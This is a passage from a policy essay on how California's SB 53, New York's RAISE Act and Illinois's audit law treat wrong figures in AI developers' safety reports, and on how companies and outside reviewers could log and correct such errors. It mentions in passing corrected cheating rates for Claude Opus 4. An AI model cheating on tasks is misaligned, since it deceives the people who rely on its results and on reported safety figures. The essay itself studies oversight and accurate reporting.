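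California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, who must publish a report whenever they release a new or substantially modified model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through a single incident of certain kinds. A model's general failure rate on harmful requests may have little to do with this risk.

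The law bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. The invented company's original figure would probably be exempt, because nobody there knew about the cut-off answers. No provision then requires the company to correct the report. If it repeated the 4% in its next system card after finding the error, it could hardly claim good faith. A court might have to decide whether leaving the old figure online counts as making the statement again.

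California does not require developers to correct even their reports of serious safety incidents. A developer that learns more after filing one "may" amend it. The EU code is much stricter here, requiring companies to update their reports on unresolved incidents at least every four weeks and to send a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

A comment on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban on misleading statements encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The required summaries limit how much a large developer can leave unsaid, but the ban could also discourage corrections. A correction draws attention to a statement that might have been illegal, and a company that never re-checks its figures can more easily say that it believed them.

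New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) has the same ban and good-faith exception, and it also does not require correction of a published report. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the large developers subject to it.

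New York requires some corrections, but not of safety figures such as failure rates. Large developers must file a statement with their business names, addresses, certain owners and contacts. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the state can fine them $1,000 a day if they fail to correct false information in it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the new regulator can consider additional reporting or publication requirements, but warns that the White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws.

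Legislators in California and New York considered compulsory audits and dropped them. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 lists the removal of independent audits that would have started in 2030, and New York removed its audit requirement in March 2026. Illinois then adopted an audit requirement in July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that large developers will need a yearly independent audit from 2028 and must publish a redacted version within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act and assesses its internal controls. This may reveal a wrong figure, but recalculating scores is not part of the auditor's task.

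In September 2026, California's governor signed two more laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). An earlier version of AB 1405, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, barred auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report. Under that rule, auditors would be answerable for their own statements but not for those of the companies they audit.

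New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill introduced in July, comes closer to a check on the published record. Each year, an outside verifier would examine whether a large developer's public statements about catastrophic risk conflicted with the verifier's own findings. The verifier, not the developer, would publish a summary. The developer would still have no duty to correct a conflicting statement, but it would find a known error harder to ignore.

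### How much to correct

Since the law leaves most errors to the companies, they need their own policy. They could correct every wrong figure, however small the change, because they can't know everything readers use their figures for. The corrected cheating rates for Claude Opus 4, for example, could have mattered more to customers than to Anthropic. A rule without exceptions also removes the temptation to call an embarrassing error unimportant. And small errors can add up. If five faults each hid 0.3 percentage points, the true rate behind a published 4% would be 5.5%, although no single fault would take the figure past a 5% limit.

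Re-grading costs little if the company has kept its transcripts. Repeating a test that needs expert testers costs far more, and the company may no longer have the old model. Readers can also follow only so many corrections. If a company publishes ten system cards a year with 300 figures in each, and 2% of the figures are wrong, it would have 60 corrections to make each year. If it announced each one separately, customers would soon stop reading them and could miss an important one.

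A company could instead correct only the errors that change a decision and let its next report supersede the rest. Developers replace their models within months, and the people who would repeat an old test are often the ones testing the next model. Changing a retired model's score by a tenth of a point takes time they could spend looking for dangerous behaviour in a model that customers are about to use. If the company runs its old and new models on the repaired test, the next report can also compare them, which is more useful to readers than a corrected old score. The EU code similarly makes the required level of detail proportionate to the risk and doesn't ask companies to repeat assessments that are still appropriate.

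However, supersession misleads readers when the old figure was wrong, because they will assume it was right for the old instrument. The next report may also be a long way off. If the invented company had found its error one month after a report and published the next one at six months, customers would have relied on the 4% for another five months. The company would also be guessing which decisions the error affects, since it doesn't know what its customers decided.

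Either policy can put an honest company at a disadvantage, because a buyer who compares its corrected 7% with a rival's unchecked 4% will probably prefer the rival. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if they approached dangerous limits, and that some made pausing depend on what competitors do. A correction is a much smaller sacrifice than a pause, but a company could leave its old figures alone for similar reasons. Companies could reduce this disadvantage by publishing how many figures they have re-checked. Three errors in 300 re-checked figures should worry a buyer less than no reported errors from a company that has checked nothing.

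The best policy is to log every known error but announce only a few. The company would keep one public, machine-readable list with the old and new value of each wrong figure, and write a full notice only when the decision procedure requires one. A researcher can easily read sixty lines a year, and customers would hear only about errors that could affect them. The company can list a suspect figure as unchecked if it is too expensive to check, and add an expression of concern if a conclusion depends on it.

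### Who decides

Under that policy, the company would still choose which errors deserve a notice, and it has money at stake. At each step of the procedure, it could choose the answer that suits it. It could describe a broken grader as an old definition, and so issue a supersession instead of a correction, or decide that its conclusion had never depended on the faulty figure. An outside body with access to the transcripts could reject such excuses and would be less exposed to pressure from within the company. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers recommend that OpenAI's leaders lose their power to override the company's own safety advisory group.

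Outside reviewers are more useful when a developer keeps its evidence secret. Anthropic told Casar that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the behaviour in its cybersecurity incidents. Casar replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while Anthropic withheld the logs. Publishing complete logs might give attackers working methods, so giving a reviewer private access is a reasonable compromise. Readers would then have to trust the reviewer, as they do with METR's heavily redacted review of Anthropic's automated research.

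Outside bodies have conflicts of interest too, especially if the company chooses and pays them. The New York bill would forbid developers from tying a verifier's payment to its conclusions, and neither side could hold a financial stake in the other. But until 2029 the developer could choose any verifier that met these conditions, and a verifier that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is guaranteed. From 2029 the state would accredit verifiers, and the regulator could restrict them from taking jobs at AI companies.

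Outsiders can also be slow or mistaken. With yearly audits, the public might not learn of a fault that appears just after one audit until about 13 months later, counting the 30 days that Illinois allows for publication. In two of its reviews, METR repeated Anthropic's miscount of a staff survey.

The company should correct its own errors as soon as it can, without waiting for permission. An outside reviewer should be able to attach an expression of concern that the company can't remove, and to challenge how the company classifies an error.

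The reviewer needs to examine only a random sample of the logged errors. If the company logged 60 errors in a year and wrongly treated six of them as minor, a reviewer who examined 20 at random would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one of the six. Checking the log can't reveal errors that the company never logged, so the reviewer should also pick some published figures at random and re-grade their transcripts. From 2028, auditors in Illinois could do both when they assess a developer's internal controls, if the developer has kept the transcripts.
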